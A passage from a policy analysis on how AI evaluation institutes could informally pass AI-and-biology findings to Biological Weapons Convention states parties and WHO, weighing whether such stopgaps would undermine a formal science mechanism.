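Much of this needs no decision by the states parties together.

| Step | Who has to agree | Earliest likely date |
|---|---|---|
| An institute briefs delegates | The institute, and UNIDIR or the support unit as host | Early 2027 |
| A delegation submits a working paper on its institute's results | One government | The next BWC meeting |
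| A government names its contact for AI and biology | One government | Any time |
| Institutes adopt a shared form | Two or more institutes | Within months |
| An institute lends an official to the support unit or WHO | The government and the host, under the host's staff rules | 2027 |
| WHO asks its advisory group how institutes should report | WHO | The group's next meeting |
| The support unit gets a standing task of collecting experts' views | All BWC states parties, by consensus | The 2027 Review Conference |
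| The science mechanism starts, with AI as a topic | All BWC states parties, by consensus | 2027, with a first report in 2028 |
| The confidence-building forms include a question on AI testing | All BWC states parties, by consensus | After a review that would begin in 2027 |

A working paper is the safest early step because it can reach other states even when a meeting collapses, as one did in December 2025. The draft also encourages states to present their national approaches, so an evaluator could join the delegation and answer questions.

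A seconded official would be more useful but harder to arrange. Other delegations might suspect, with some reason, that a British or American evaluator inside the support unit was working for their own government. Seconding two officials from different regions and publishing what they may work on would make that suspicion easier to answer.

The InterAcademy Partnership's trial of the science mechanism needed no mandate from states. An institute could use the same format to test a form and a warning with a harmless finding, with officials from about ten countries acting as the national contacts. The organisers would time how long the warning took to reach each health ministry and ask each official what they would do about it.

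These steps cannot give countries a right to receive warnings. A government can stop its briefings after an election, and an institute can drop a country from its mailing list. Only a decision by the states parties, or a formal agreement with WHO, would give Uganda's health ministry grounds to complain if the warnings stopped.

### Would informal links take the pressure off?

Some supporters of the science mechanism may worry that briefings and mailing lists would make it seem unnecessary. A delegation that disliked the mechanism could cite the briefings as a reason not to pay for a committee. The BWC's history gives this worry some support, because after the protocol failed, states went on meeting and exchanging reports for two decades before they returned to verification.

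However, the informal work came after the protocol talks had ended, so it can hardly have caused their failure. The UN Secretary-General's investigation mechanism is a better test of whether stopgaps prevent formal agreements, because the General Assembly set it up in 1987 to investigate both chemical and biological attacks. Ten years later the chemical treaty got its own organisation, which took over almost all chemical investigations. Biology has no such body, and UNODA describes the mechanism as the only international one for investigating alleged biological attacks. States therefore built a permanent institution for chemical weapons even though a stopgap already existed. Two cases prove little, but they do not suggest that stopgaps are the obstacle.

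The objection also assumes that the states holding up the package want advice on AI and would make concessions to get it. Their known complaints are about other matters. Withholding a briefing on laboratory troubleshooting would put no pressure on Russia over observers, and would mainly hurt governments that have no institute to advise them.

The objection is stronger on funding. The same few countries tend to pay for voluntary work of this kind, and a treasury that already funds an informal link may resist paying for a formal one too. Confusion is also a risk. SIPRI advises states parties to use complementary forums "without creating parallel standards". If WHO, the institutes' network and the BWC each ended up with a different form, a small ministry would have to reconcile three documents, and the formal body would be left to resolve the differences.

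Both problems are manageable if the people who start an informal link plan for its end. They could use one form and one contact list from the start, and offer both to the science mechanism once it exists. They could set an expiry date, perhaps the end of 2028, so that donors would have to decide again whether to fund the link. They could also keep a public list of the questions from states that no institute would answer. A long list would give delegates a concrete argument for a body with the authority to ask such questions.
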